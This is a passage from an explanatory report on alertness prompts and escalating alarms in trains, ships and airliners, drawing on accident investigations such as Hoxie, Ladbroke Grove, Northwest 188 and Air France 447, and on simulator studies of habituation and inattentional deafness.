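$$v\ \text{mph} \times \frac{2400}{v}\ \text{s} = \frac{2400}{3600}\ \text{miles} \approx 0.67\ \text{miles}$$

before the light comes on. At 50 mph, the light, whistle and valve add about 0.4 miles, so the train travels more than a mile after the engineer's last action before it even begins to brake.

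Ordinary control movements count as resets because engineers disliked the older devices. A pedal that had to be held down kept the engineer in one position, and a separate button added a task. In a letter to the FRA, the NTSB (1991) wrote that engineers often tampered with alerters that got in the way of their work. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990) reports that an electrical short to the engineer's seat could defeat one touch-sensitive model. The newer design never prompts an engineer who is busy with the controls, but it also treats every control movement as a sign of attention, whatever the engineer is looking at.

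### Resets by engineers who were not watching

At about 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, near Sugar Valley, Georgia, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran past the stop signal at the end of a siding and hit another train nearly head-on. Three crew members died. The engineer who passed the signal testified that the alerter had gone off about midway through the siding and that he had reset it. He had been awake for more than 17 hours. The NTSB concluded that he was asleep, distracted or inattentive.

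The board also suspected that he had answered the alerter a second time without fully waking. It cited the sleep researcher Donald Tepas, who had described how a sleeping person can recognise a familiar light or sound and respond by reflex. In a dark cab, the flashing light was bright enough to see through closed eyelids, and a touch on the wiper switch would have restarted the timer.

The evidence for this second reset is weak. The event recorder put the engineer's last throttle movement about 2,500 feet from the collision and his emergency braking 361 feet from it. At the train's average speed of 39.6 feet per second, the time between them was

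$$\frac{2500 - 361}{39.6} \approx 54\ \text{s}$$

which is less than the 60 seconds the timer ran before the light came on. The 2,500 feet is approximate, so the light may have come on just before he braked, but the figures don't require it. The engineer's own account of the earlier reset is firmer evidence. He answered that prompt and still failed to stop at a signal that test crews could see from 1,385 feet away, or about 35 seconds at his speed.

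In a clearer case, an engineer reset an alerter while barely awake before a collision near Macdona, Texas, on 28 June 2004. His Union Pacific freight train hit another train that was moving off the main line into a siding. The crash punctured a tank car full of chlorine, and three people died. The NTSB (2006) blamed the crew's fatigue. The engineer had spent only about an hour and a half in bed in the previous 31 hours, though he had also napped on a sofa.

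In the last few minutes, the engineer passed a signal that required him to prepare to stop, but he was travelling at 46 mph. He then gave three short blasts of the horn and moved the throttle down one notch. At that speed the alerter's timer ran for a little over 50 seconds, and his use of the controls kept the alerter from going off. He didn't dim his headlight for the other train, as engineers normally do, or brake during the seven seconds when the stop signal was in view. Investigators concluded that he had probably slept briefly one or more times before falling into a deeper sleep. They thought he could keep moving the throttle and resetting the alerter after losing the ability to interpret signals because both actions are so well practised.

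At Macdona, the escalation sequence never began because the system had classed the engineer as alert, so a louder whistle or faster braking would have made no difference.

In a third collision, at Hoxie, Arkansas, on 17 August 2014, an automatic horn was probably resetting the alerter some of the time. Another Union Pacific train passed a stop signal at 2:28 a.m. and hit an oncoming freight train, killing both people in its own cab. Its locomotive had a horn sequencer, which plays the long-long-short-long pattern required at road crossings after the engineer presses a switch once. On this series of 40 locomotives, every blast, not just the first, restarted the alerter's timer. The sequencer ran for just over four minutes during the approach to the collision.

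NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* lists the sequencer as a contributing factor. The main cause was that both crew members had fallen asleep, the engineer partly because his sleep apnea was inadequately treated. The Federal Railroad Administration, writing before that investigation was complete, was more cautious about the alerter. The crash had destroyed the lead locomotive's recorder, so investigators relied on one farther back and could not rule out that the engineer had also been resetting the alerter by hand. The FRA calculated that without the automatic resets, the alerter could have gone off twice while the horn was cycling. It could not have gone off again after the engineer switched the sequencer off, because the impact came 44 seconds later and the alerter's timer ran for 53 seconds.

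He also changed the throttle once while the horn was sounding. He may already have been drifting in and out of sleep, operating controls much as the Macdona engineer had. But if he fell asleep only after switching off the horn, even a correctly wired alerter would have been too slow.

Union Pacific modified the locomotives. FRA rules now require the engineer to take direct action to reset the timer, and since 2017 they have required an alerter on every lead locomotive that travels faster than 25 mph. The direct-action requirement addresses the fault at Hoxie, but a half-asleep engineer can still meet it by moving the throttle.

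### Whether a harder reset would help

As with Autopilot, crash investigations leave out cases where a prompt roused someone in time. Crashes of trains without an alerter partly offset this bias, although what would have happened with an alerter is a matter of judgement.

On 2 July 1997, near Delia, Kansas, a Union Pacific train entered a siding at about 2 a.m., passed the stop signal at the far end and hit the side of another train. The collision killed the first train's engineer, who had probably fallen asleep in the siding. The train had taken 9 minutes and 24 seconds to travel the length of the siding, and the NTSB (1999) concluded that an alerter "may have helped the engineer stay awake".

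If the engineer had stopped touching the controls, even a two-minute timer would have run out well before the train reached the end of the siding. The train would then have braked unless he responded. This automatic braking is the stronger argument for an alerter, because it works even if the prompt doesn't make the engineer more attentive.

His behavior at the end is less encouraging. He did not answer repeated radio calls, and he was slow to react when the other crew flashed their headlight. He may have woken up when they sounded their horn, because he dimmed his own headlight, a routine courtesy to an oncoming train, but he did not brake. If the horn produced only a habitual response, an alerter's whistle might have done the same.

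After Sugar Valley, the NTSB recommended that the railroad industry study cognitive alerters, which an engineer would have to think to cancel and could not reset by reflex. It also asked the FRA to research the best design. The FRA agreed to fund a prototype, but the contractor withdrew, saying there was no market for it now that railroads were planning systems to keep trains apart automatically. In 1997 the FRA declined to spend more on the idea, for much the same reason. The NTSB classed this response as unacceptable and in 1999 asked for cognitive alerters to be compulsory on lines without automatic train separation.

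*Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a simple cognitive task with a standard alerter in sessions of four or eight hours, by day and by night. The first phase had only four participants, all university students, which is too few to settle whether a cognitive task works as an alerter.

A cognitive alerter would probably be harder to answer while asleep, but an engineer solving a small puzzle would be looking away from the track, perhaps as a signal came into view. Tesla's much simpler prompts drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display. A puzzle also tests only whether the engineer is awake, so it wouldn't detect that an awake engineer had misread the last signal.

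### What simulator tests can show

The FRA has twice paid for simulator studies of how engineers respond to alerters. In the first, Rohter and Jacobius recruited 16 engineers from the Soo Line railroad to drive a simulated freight train over a route they knew. Each was scheduled to make four runs of about an hour and a half over two days. The simulator scored their braking, throttle use and horn use at crossings, as well as the forces within the train.

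| Average driving score | With alerter | Without alerter |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| Unrested | 79.5% | 80.7% |

The alerter did not visibly improve the engineers' scores, which were 79.8% overall with it and 80.5% without. Only eight of the 16 engineers did runs both with and without the alerter, and their scores allow a fairer comparison. They averaged 80.1% with it and 82.2% without, but one engineer accounts for much of that gap, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

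The test was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Engineers counted as "unrested" after at least four hours of work or simulator driving, because working-time rules prevented the researchers from testing them straight after a full shift. Rested and unrested engineers scored about the same, so the scoring may not have been sensitive to tiredness. The alerter was also tested together with a foot pedal for the horn, bell and emergency brake. As a final hazard, Rohter and Jacobius had filmed locomotives approaching on the same track, but every engineer entered the yard slowly enough to avoid being surprised.

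Unrested engineers got an average of 17.4 prompts per run, compared with 14.7 for rested ones, which suggests that they went longer without touching the controls. They answered every prompt, typically within about three seconds, and the train never braked automatically. This perfect response record did not come with better driving.

Three decades later, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues tested directly for habituation in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (2024). Nine experienced engineers each spent four to six hours in a simulator, and the team analysed every run except the first, which they treated as a trial. This alerter showed a silent five-second countdown before it sounded. The analysis covered 288 times an engineer responded by pressing the button. These responses took 3.66 seconds on average, so engineers typically responded before the sound.

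The researchers occasionally played an unfamiliar tone to distinguish habituation from fatigue. A new stimulus should briefly restore a habituated response, but it should not help someone who is tired. Habituated engineers should therefore have answered the alerter more slowly just before a tone than just after it. The engineers averaged 3.52 seconds before and 3.75 seconds after, which is the opposite of what habituation predicts, though the difference was not statistically significant. The team saw no sign of habituation in more than 43 hours of video.

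Such a small study cannot rule out habituation, and several features of the design made it hard to detect. The researchers' computer made a sound whenever it reminded them to act as the train dispatcher. Engineers heard these reminders and often responded to them, so they got 89 novel sounds on top of the 68 planned ones. The sounds may have been too close together for habituation to develop. The engineers were probably more attentive than usual because the route and some of the operating rules were unfamiliar and strangers were watching. Ozdemir and colleagues recommend repeating the study on real locomotives.

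A more basic problem is that the engineers had worked on the railroad for an average of 17.5 years and knew alerters well. Most of their habituation may have happened years before they entered the simulator, in which case a few more hours would have added little. Pressing the button automatically, the other worry about alerters, could also produce fast responses. Jenkins's volunteers responded to light flashes fastest when they were most alert, but they did not have years of practice responding to the same signal.

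Engineers had to press a different button when they heard an unfamiliar tone, and they missed 9 of the 68 tones, sometimes while busy with other tasks or while other alerts were sounding. Yet they answered every alerter prompt before it triggered the brakes. The comparison isn't exact, because an alerter keeps going until someone responds, but it suggests that an engineer can consistently answer the alerter in time and still miss other signals.

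Cameras could in principle replace control movements as the measure of alertness. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed camera with nine passenger-train engineers, five of whom also wore eye-tracking glasses. Both systems showed promise for detecting fatigue. But engineers shift in their seats and stand up, especially as they tire, so the camera tended to lose sight of their faces when it was needed most. Several cameras might keep their faces in view, but would cost more. The glasses slipped, and for one engineer they lost track of the pupils for five minutes. Neither system is yet reliable enough to depend on from minute to minute.

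### Warnings that drivers cancel by habit

Experience in Italy and Britain suggests that basing warnings on signals instead of a timer is not enough to make drivers take notice if they can cancel the warnings with a button.

Ozdemir and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Pasquini, Rizzo and Save of an Italian train driver who passed a stop signal despite a warning sound that he had to acknowledge by pressing a button. Pasquini and colleagues found that the system's warnings were usually uninformative or inaccurate, which encouraged drivers to press the button without working out what a warning meant. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button to silence the sound as soon as it began, and many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the warning. The study is observational and gives no error rate, but it describes behaviour that the American investigators could only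 infer from recorders.

Britain's Automatic Warning System produced a similar habit, even though its warnings were accurate. A magnet between the rails, about 180 metres before a signal, triggers a bell in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it is not. When the horn sounds, the driver must press a button within a few seconds or the train brakes. Pressing the button turns a disc in the cab yellow and black as a reminder.

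The weakness is that the same horn sounds for caution and red signals. A driver following another train on a busy line may hear it at signal after signal, and the right response is nearly always to cancel it and keep going, perhaps more slowly. If the signal is red, the original system does nothing more to stop the train once the driver has cancelled the horn.

On 5 October 1999, at Ladbroke Grove in west London, a driver cancelled the warning at a red signal and continued into the path of an express train. Thirty-one people died. A Canadian review, *In Cab Warning Systems* (2021), lists the crash among rail accidents it links to complacency, poor alarm design and other failings. The habit of cancelling warnings is only one explanation for the crash. The signal was also notoriously hard to see, the sun was low, and the driver had only recently qualified.

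Britain added automatic train stops partly because drivers cancelled warnings out of habit. The Train Protection and Warning System brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, and the driver cannot prevent this by acknowledging a warning. Regulations had made the system compulsory two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash. American railroads have since installed positive train control, which also stops a train that is about to pass a stop signal. The NTSB found that it would have prevented the collision at Hoxie.

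An alerter stops the train if the engineer fails to respond, so a reflex is enough to keep it moving. An automatic train stop brakes based on the train's speed and position, whether or not the driver is alert. The FRA was therefore right to prefer train control when it rejected the cognitive alerter in 1997. But railroads did not finish installing train control on the required lines until the end of 2020, and the crashes at Macdona and Hoxie happened in the meantime.

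### The bridge watch alarm

If a ship's officer on watch does not respond, the alarm calls other people. A ship cannot use braking the way a train does, because it takes a long time to stop and can still drift onto rocks with its engines off.

The full name of this device is the bridge navigational watch alarm system. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set the standard for it in 2002 in resolution MSC.128(75).

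| Stage | When it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant period | At the last reset | Nothing, for 3 to 12 minutes depending on the setting |
| Visual prompt | When the dormant period ends | A light comes on on the bridge |
| First audible alarm | 15 seconds later | A sound on the bridge |
| Second audible alarm | 15 seconds later | A sound where the captain or a backup officer is |
| Third audible alarm | 90 seconds later | A sound where other crew members who can help are |

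On larger ships, the last interval can last up to three minutes, to give the captain or backup officer time to reach the bridge. Ships other than passenger ships can sound the second alarm in all the remote locations at once and leave out the third.

The standard guards against some ways of cheating. The officer can reset the alarm only from parts of the bridge with a proper view out, so nobody can silence it from a cabin. Holding the button down does not extend the dormant period. Only the captain should be able to change the interval or switch the alarm off. However, a single press resets the alarm, and the standard also allows resets by signals from other bridge equipment if they register the officer's activity and alertness. An officer who is awake but looking at a phone can therefore reset the alarm easily.

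The dormant period is long compared with a locomotive's. At the maximum setting, the captain hears nothing until twelve and a half minutes after the last reset. A ship travelling at 14 knots covers

$$14 \times \frac{12.5}{60} \approx 2.9\ \text{nautical miles}$$

in that time. At the minimum setting, the figure is about 0.8. The captain then has to wake up, get to the bridge and work out where the ship is, usually in the dark. This is enough in the open sea but may be too late near a coast. A short interval gives better protection there, at the price of up to 80 prompts in a four-hour watch instead of 20.

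Calling a second person has one clear advantage over making the prompt louder, because it doesn't depend on the first person recovering. It also works better than having a second person sitting alongside. All the trains that ran past signals in the three alerter crashes had a conductor in the cab, whose job included watching the signals. At Hoxie the conductor had fallen asleep too, and at Sugar Valley the NTSB thought the conductor was either asleep or distracted. People who share a monotonous job at three in the morning are likely to tire together. On a ship, the captain may be asleep as well, but the alarm is meant to wake the captain, and a sleeping officer on the bridge can't cancel it without waking up enough to press a button.

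### Groundings with the alarm switched off

The alarm addresses a common problem. In a 2004 study of accidents, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that a third of the groundings it reviewed involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. International rules phased in the watch alarm for most commercial ships from 2011 and require it to be on whenever a ship is under way at sea. In three groundings that the branch later investigated, the ship had an alarm but nobody was using it.

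The cargo ship *Danio* ran aground in the Farne Islands, off north-east England, in March 2013 after the officer on watch fell asleep with no separate lookout to wake him. The alarm was designed for this situation. If he had slept through its light and first sound, it would have alerted the captain.

In February 2015, the *Lysblink Seaways* hit the Scottish coast at full speed at about 2:30 a.m. The officer, again alone on the bridge, had been drinking and had stopped paying attention. The damage was so severe that the owners scrapped the ship. Investigators said the watch alarm could have alerted the rest of the crew to his condition. It probably would have if he had been unconscious, but if he was awake, he might have pressed the button every few minutes without checking the ship's position.

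The *Ruyter* ran onto Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, in October 2017 with nobody on the bridge. The captain, the only person on watch, had left, and somebody had switched off the alertness alarm. Such an alarm is most likely to work when the bridge is empty, because nobody is there to reset it by habit. Had it been on, it would have called the chief officer within twelve and a half minutes of the last reset, though whether that was soon enough would have depended on when the captain left and which interval he had chosen. Allowing only the captain to switch off the alarm offers no protection when the captain is the one on watch.

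Three groundings cannot show how often crews leave the alarm off, or how well it works when it is on. But the investigations show that a well-designed escalation sequence can still fail because the people it checks can turn it off. The locomotive rules are stricter and require the alerter to be working whenever the locomotive is in use.

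## Cockpit warnings and checks on inactive pilots

An airliner's main safeguards against inattention are a large set of condition alarms and a second pilot, who can notice when the first has stopped responding. Some airliners also have a timer that prompts pilots who have touched no controls for a while. A locomotive alerter is similar, but it allows far less time and brakes the train automatically if the driver doesn't respond.

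In 2009, one crew flew past its destination without noticing a series of silent messages, and another flight crashed after a stall warning had sounded continuously for nearly a minute.

### How airliner alerts are ranked

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to rank cockpit alerts by how urgently the crew must notice and respond, as set out in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022).

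| Level | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses. The rule requires alerts to help the crew work out what to do and to disappear once the condition has ended. Guidance collected by the US Department of Transportation (2013) also calls for a distinctive tone for master warnings and another for master cautions, so a pilot can tell how urgent an alert is before reading it.

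The ranking is not an escalation sequence. An engine fire produces a warning at once, and a minor fault does not become a warning just because nobody has looked at it. But some systems, of which the terrain warning is the best known, raise an alert's rank as a danger gets closer.

A terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of the ground. When it predicts a collision roughly a minute ahead, an amber light comes on and a voice calls out a caution such as "terrain ahead". If the aircraft continues to within about half a minute of the predicted collision, the light turns red and the voice commands "pull up". The exact words and timings vary between models. Similarly, with an older function that uses the measured height above the ground, a pilot who descends too fast near the ground first hears "sink rate" and then "pull up".

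Unlike the later stages of most engagement prompts in cars, "pull up" gives the pilot new information. The pilot learns that the ground is closer and that it is time to climb. Pilots normally silence the warning by flying away from the terrain, which is a much better reset than pressing a button.

Pilots can still switch the system off, which they sometimes need to do near airports that are missing from its map. In May 2012, the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched the system off after it warned of a mountain ahead, apparently because he thought the map was wrong. The aircraft hit the mountain, and all 45 people on board died.

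### Timers for pilots who touch nothing

Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Report on pilot incapacitation management* that Boeing's timer, the Crew Alertness Monitor, tracks when the pilots last used certain controls, including the autopilot panel, the flight computer's keypads and the radio transmit switches. If they use none of these for a set time, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears on the display for engine data and crew alerts. The monitor does not do this below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps extended, when pilots are normally busy.

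*Crew Alertness Monitor*, a post on a German aviation forum that appears to quote an operating manual, puts the set time at 37 minutes. The message begins as an advisory, becomes a caution after a short time without a response, and finally becomes a warning. Pressing any monitored switch clears it. At a typical cruising speed of 480 knots, the aircraft covers

$$480 \times \frac{37}{60} \approx 296\ \text{nautical miles}$$

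before the first message. A freight train covers about two-thirds of a mile before its alerter's light comes on. The long interval suits cruise flight, in which the autopilot can hold course and height for hours and alert pilots may have no reason to touch anything. The cost is that both pilots could sleep for half an hour before the timer ran out.

Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s. It gave a visual alert after a preset period of 5, 10 or 25 minutes without inputs, and a sound after another minute. Rutten and colleagues report that a study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that inputs alone were not enough to judge whether fatigue was impairing a crew, and suggested that the device might also need to measure eye movements.

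A system could also detect sleep more directly. In a study by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, twelve first officers wore sensors on Boeing 747 flights between London and Miami, and most showed signs of sleepiness and sleep. Later work for the CAA found that monitoring wrist movement could detect sleep lasting longer than four to five minutes, but not sleepiness. This led to a wrist-worn alarm, which the CAA's *Wakefulness on the Civil Flight Deck* (2003) evaluated as a way to keep one pilot awake while the other took an authorised nap.

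The wrist alarm would detect a sleeping pilot much sooner than a 37-minute timer. But a pilot who has slept for five minutes may wake groggy (sleep inertia). The CAA researchers worried that the alarm could therefore leave pilots less alert just when they had to respond. An alarm that detected sleepiness could avoid this problem by sounding before the pilot fell asleep.

None of these devices can land an airliner if the crew stays unresponsive. The avionics maker Garmin sells a system for some smaller aircraft that can divert to an airport and land when it detects no input from the pilot, which is a much stronger fallback than a louder message.

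### Northwest 188 and the silent messages

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers, flew past Minneapolis at 37,000 feet. Its pilots had been out of radio contact for about an hour and a quarter. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the incident to their failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight. Both pilots said they had not fallen asleep.

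The lapse began at 6:57 p.m., when the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change radio frequency but probably dialled in the new one without pressing the button to activate it. The captain was probably out of the cockpit and so didn't notice the mistake. After the captain returned, the pilots began discussing a confusing new system for bidding for work schedules. They opened their laptops, which airline policy prohibited, and the first officer explained the system. The captain later thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes.

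Controllers called the flight more than a dozen times, but most calls probably never reached the cockpit because the main radio was on the wrong frequency. The pilots said they had a second radio tuned to the emergency frequency. The NTSB could not determine why they did not answer a call there. The volume may have been too low, the pilots may have been distracted, or the aircraft may have been out of range.

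The visual signals did reach the cockpit:

- The airline's dispatchers sent eight text messages between about 7:32 and 8:11 p.m. Each made a message indicator blink on a central screen, but the system had no sound. The laptops would probably not have blocked the pilots' view of it.
- At least nine messages about the aircraft's position appeared on the flight displays as it neared Minneapolis, because nobody had entered the landing data.
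- At about 8:01 p.m. the autopilot's displayed mode changed from following the planned route to holding a heading.

The pilots noticed none of these. They realised something was wrong only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. The captain then looked at the displays, saw no flight plan, and worked out where they were from the cities on the map. They turned back and landed safely.

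The call made the pilots look, as an engagement prompt is supposed to do. Its advantages over the text messages were that it made a sound and included a question the pilots could not answer without checking where they were.

A 37-minute timer started at the first officer's last radio reply would have run out at about 7:34 p.m., more than 38 minutes before the pilots called a controller. But it would have restarted whenever either pilot touched a monitored switch, and the NTSB's account does not establish how often they did. They might also have pressed a switch to clear the message and gone back to the laptops.

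An alarm linked to the route would have been harder to miss in this way. The patent *Flight crew response monitor* describes an alert for when an aircraft strays from its route or fails to join it, partly to guard against the crew getting distracted. On flight 188, such an alert might have sounded when the aircraft stopped following its planned route.

The controllers were slow to react too. Almost 30 minutes passed before one of them identified the flight as out of contact, although the FAA instructs controllers to consider an aircraft's behaviour suspicious after five minutes without contact. Controllers told investigators that they sometimes lost contact with airliners several times in a shift and usually regained it quickly. The NTSB thinks this experience probably made them complacent. They had correctly learned that a silent aircraft was usually harmless, much as people learn to discount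 an alarm in the cry-wolf effect.

### Air France 447 and a warning that stopped at the wrong time

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m. UTC. The two copilots then had to fly by hand without the captain, who had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier.

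The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

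The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" along with a chirping sound, was loud enough. At one stage it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to the magazine Flying, and neither copilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall continued. The aircraft's computers rejected readings of the airflow's angle as unreliable when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and they could not trigger the warning without a valid reading.

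The angle became more extreme than anyone had considered in flight tests. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back, while raising the nose could stop it. A pilot judging his actions by the sound could therefore have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct response, was making things worse.

The long warning ended within seconds of the captain's return, so he had to diagnose the problem just after its clearest sign had disappeared.

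The copilots had already ignored the warning for 54 seconds when it began stopping and restarting, and the investigators gave several possible reasons. The copilots had little training in recognising a stall and its warning, and none in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. A few very brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed like false alarms. Once the speed readings had failed, no visual display confirmed that the aircraft was close to stalling, and the pilots may have taken the aircraft's shaking for a sign that they were flying too fast. At times the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, also indicated that they should raise the nose.

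These explanations concern understanding the warning more than noticing it. The copilots also had little time to sort out the contradictions, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that their cooperation broke down. A louder alarm would not have helped them work out which instruments to trust. The stall warning also identified the condition but gave no remedy, whereas a terrain warning ends with an instruction to pull up. An instruction to lower the nose might have helped, though pilots who distrusted the warning could have distrusted the instruction too.

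The BEA recommended better training and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds, Flying reported. The warning's sudden silence is a hazard of condition alarms in general, because people can't tell from the silence alone whether the danger is over or the sensor data have become invalid.

### Alarms that pilots do not hear

A pilot with normal hearing may also fail to consciously hear a sufficiently loud alarm because another task is taking up too much of their attention. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness.

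Frédéric Dehais, a researcher at the French aerospace institute ISAE-SUPAERO, has worked with several colleagues to study why pilots fail to respond to alarms. *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, a study of fourteen pilots by Labedan, Menant and colleagues, proposed inattentional deafness as an explanation, meaning that pilots may not notice an alarm when their attention is on something else. Others had usually assumed that these pilots heard the alarm and decided to ignore it. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* then tested 28 general aviation pilots in a simulated cockpit and reported evidence of inattentional deafness.

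In a later experiment, pilots flew a simulated aerobatic aircraft while lying in a brain scanner. They had to report alarms that sounded at regular intervals, but missed about 35% of them, Dehais writes in The Conversation. When the flying became critical, parts of the prefrontal cortex, which helps control attention, became active and appeared to suppress activity in the area that processes sound.

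That is a high rate for people who knew alarms were coming and had been told to report them. However, a brain scanner is noisy, and aerobatic flying is much more demanding than cruising in an airliner, so the rate does not measure how often airline pilots miss alarms. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* examined alarms that pilots also missed outside the simulator, while flying a real aircraft under high workload.

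Inattentional deafness might partly explain why the Air France copilots said nothing about the warning, but nobody can now establish whether they heard it. It also complicates the usual advice to add a sound when a visual alert goes unanswered, because the sound may do little to alert someone struggling with an emergency, which is when the most serious alarms tend to go off.

How an alarm sounds may also matter. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested alarms with a harsh, rapidly fluctuating sound and found them a promising way to capture attention under heavy load. Adding more kinds of alarm could make them harder to notice. *Busy and confused?* cites evidence that people detect sounds less well when they are under high mental load or have to deal with many different alerts.

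### Controllers who kept responding to false alerts

Laboratory studies of the cry-wolf effect suggest that frequent false alarms should make people slower to respond. Air traffic control is a good place to test this outside the laboratory because controllers receive many false conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close together.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how quickly it did so and whether the aircraft lost the required separation. Of the alerts, 47% were false, but facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation.

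The result contrasts with the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which students with a false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond as students with a perfect one. The alerts were about equally accurate in both studies, with 53% of the controllers' alerts and 56% of the students' being true. The results probably differed because the controllers were already watching the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that the controllers often acted before the alert came on. A controller who has been following two converging aircraft can judge an alert about them at a glance, whereas the students had to turn from their tracking task to a difficult gauge.

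If so, the study is reassuring about skilled people who have good information of their own, but it offers much less evidence about operators who depend on the alarm to know when to look. It also offers little evidence that the alerts improved safety, since controllers had often dealt with the conflict already. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect.

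False alerts can be much more common than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so they could have counted a true alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports on a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Results from facilities where about half of the alerts were true may not apply to a system where hardly any are.

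### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Under this plan, known as extended minimum-crew operations, the solo periods would last about two to two and a half hours. European rules already allow a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. During the longer solo periods, no colleague would be watching to notice if the pilot fell asleep, collapsed or made a mistake, so the plan would need some other check.

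The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety. The main obstacles they identify are detecting an incapacitated pilot, the loss of cross-checking and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

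Fatigue is the most likely cause of pilot incapacitation in cruise. In the project's simulator experiment, which had few participants, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In a much larger survey of European pilots, 1,619 of the 4,161 who described a type of incapacitation or impairment mentioned fatigue, more than any other cause. The survey did not measure how often fatigue occurred. Its respondents were volunteers, and pilots' unions helped distribute it, so people with strong views on fatigue may have been more likely to reply.

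Pilots have their own escalation sequence for a colleague who does not answer. Under the "two communication rule", a pilot should strongly suspect incapacitation if the other fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages. One message is enough if the aircraft is also deviating significantly from its normal flight profile. This check is better than requiring a button press because the pilot can judge whether the answer makes sense. It does not help when the same distraction absorbs both pilots, as happened on Northwest 188.

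A second pilot is also fairly quick. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues use this average as the standard that any replacement should meet. None of the alternatives they consider clearly does:

- **Body sensors and cameras** can track heart rate, brain activity or eye closure, but no single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation. If engineers make the system very sensitive, it gives many false warnings. If they make it more selective, a pilot may be asleep or dead for several minutes before it can reliably tell. Sunglasses and changing light also interfere with eye tracking, and pilots may refuse to wear intrusive sensors.
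- **Monitoring of control inputs** can reveal nonsensical actions, but in cruise a pilot may have nothing to do for long periods.
- **Visits by cabin crew**, perhaps every 15 minutes, could also relieve boredom. But if a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay before discovery would be seven and a half minutes, five times the standard. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew at all.

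The researchers therefore suggest that the solo pilot may need a timed responsiveness check like the one on trains. A prompt every three minutes would meet the standard in the best case, since it would come 90 seconds after a collapse on average. In a solo period of 150 minutes, that means

$$\frac{150}{3} = 50\ \text{prompts}$$

and the time the system waited for an answer would add to the delay. Rutten and colleagues warn in their 2024 report that pilots might come to answer automatically, as train drivers have done. They note too that a body can hold down a pedal after its owner has lost consciousness, as happened in a rail accident at Waterfall, Australia, in 2003. A simple check would also miss a pilot who was confused but still able to press a button.

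Even fast detection would leave a gap before anyone took over. The resting pilot might need several minutes to reach the cockpit, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. There is a similar delay when a ship's watch alarm has to wake the captain, but an aircraft can also lose cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, people can act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure, and the resting pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time. For this reason, the researchers want aircraft flown this way to be able to descend, avoid other traffic and deal with fires without a pilot's help.

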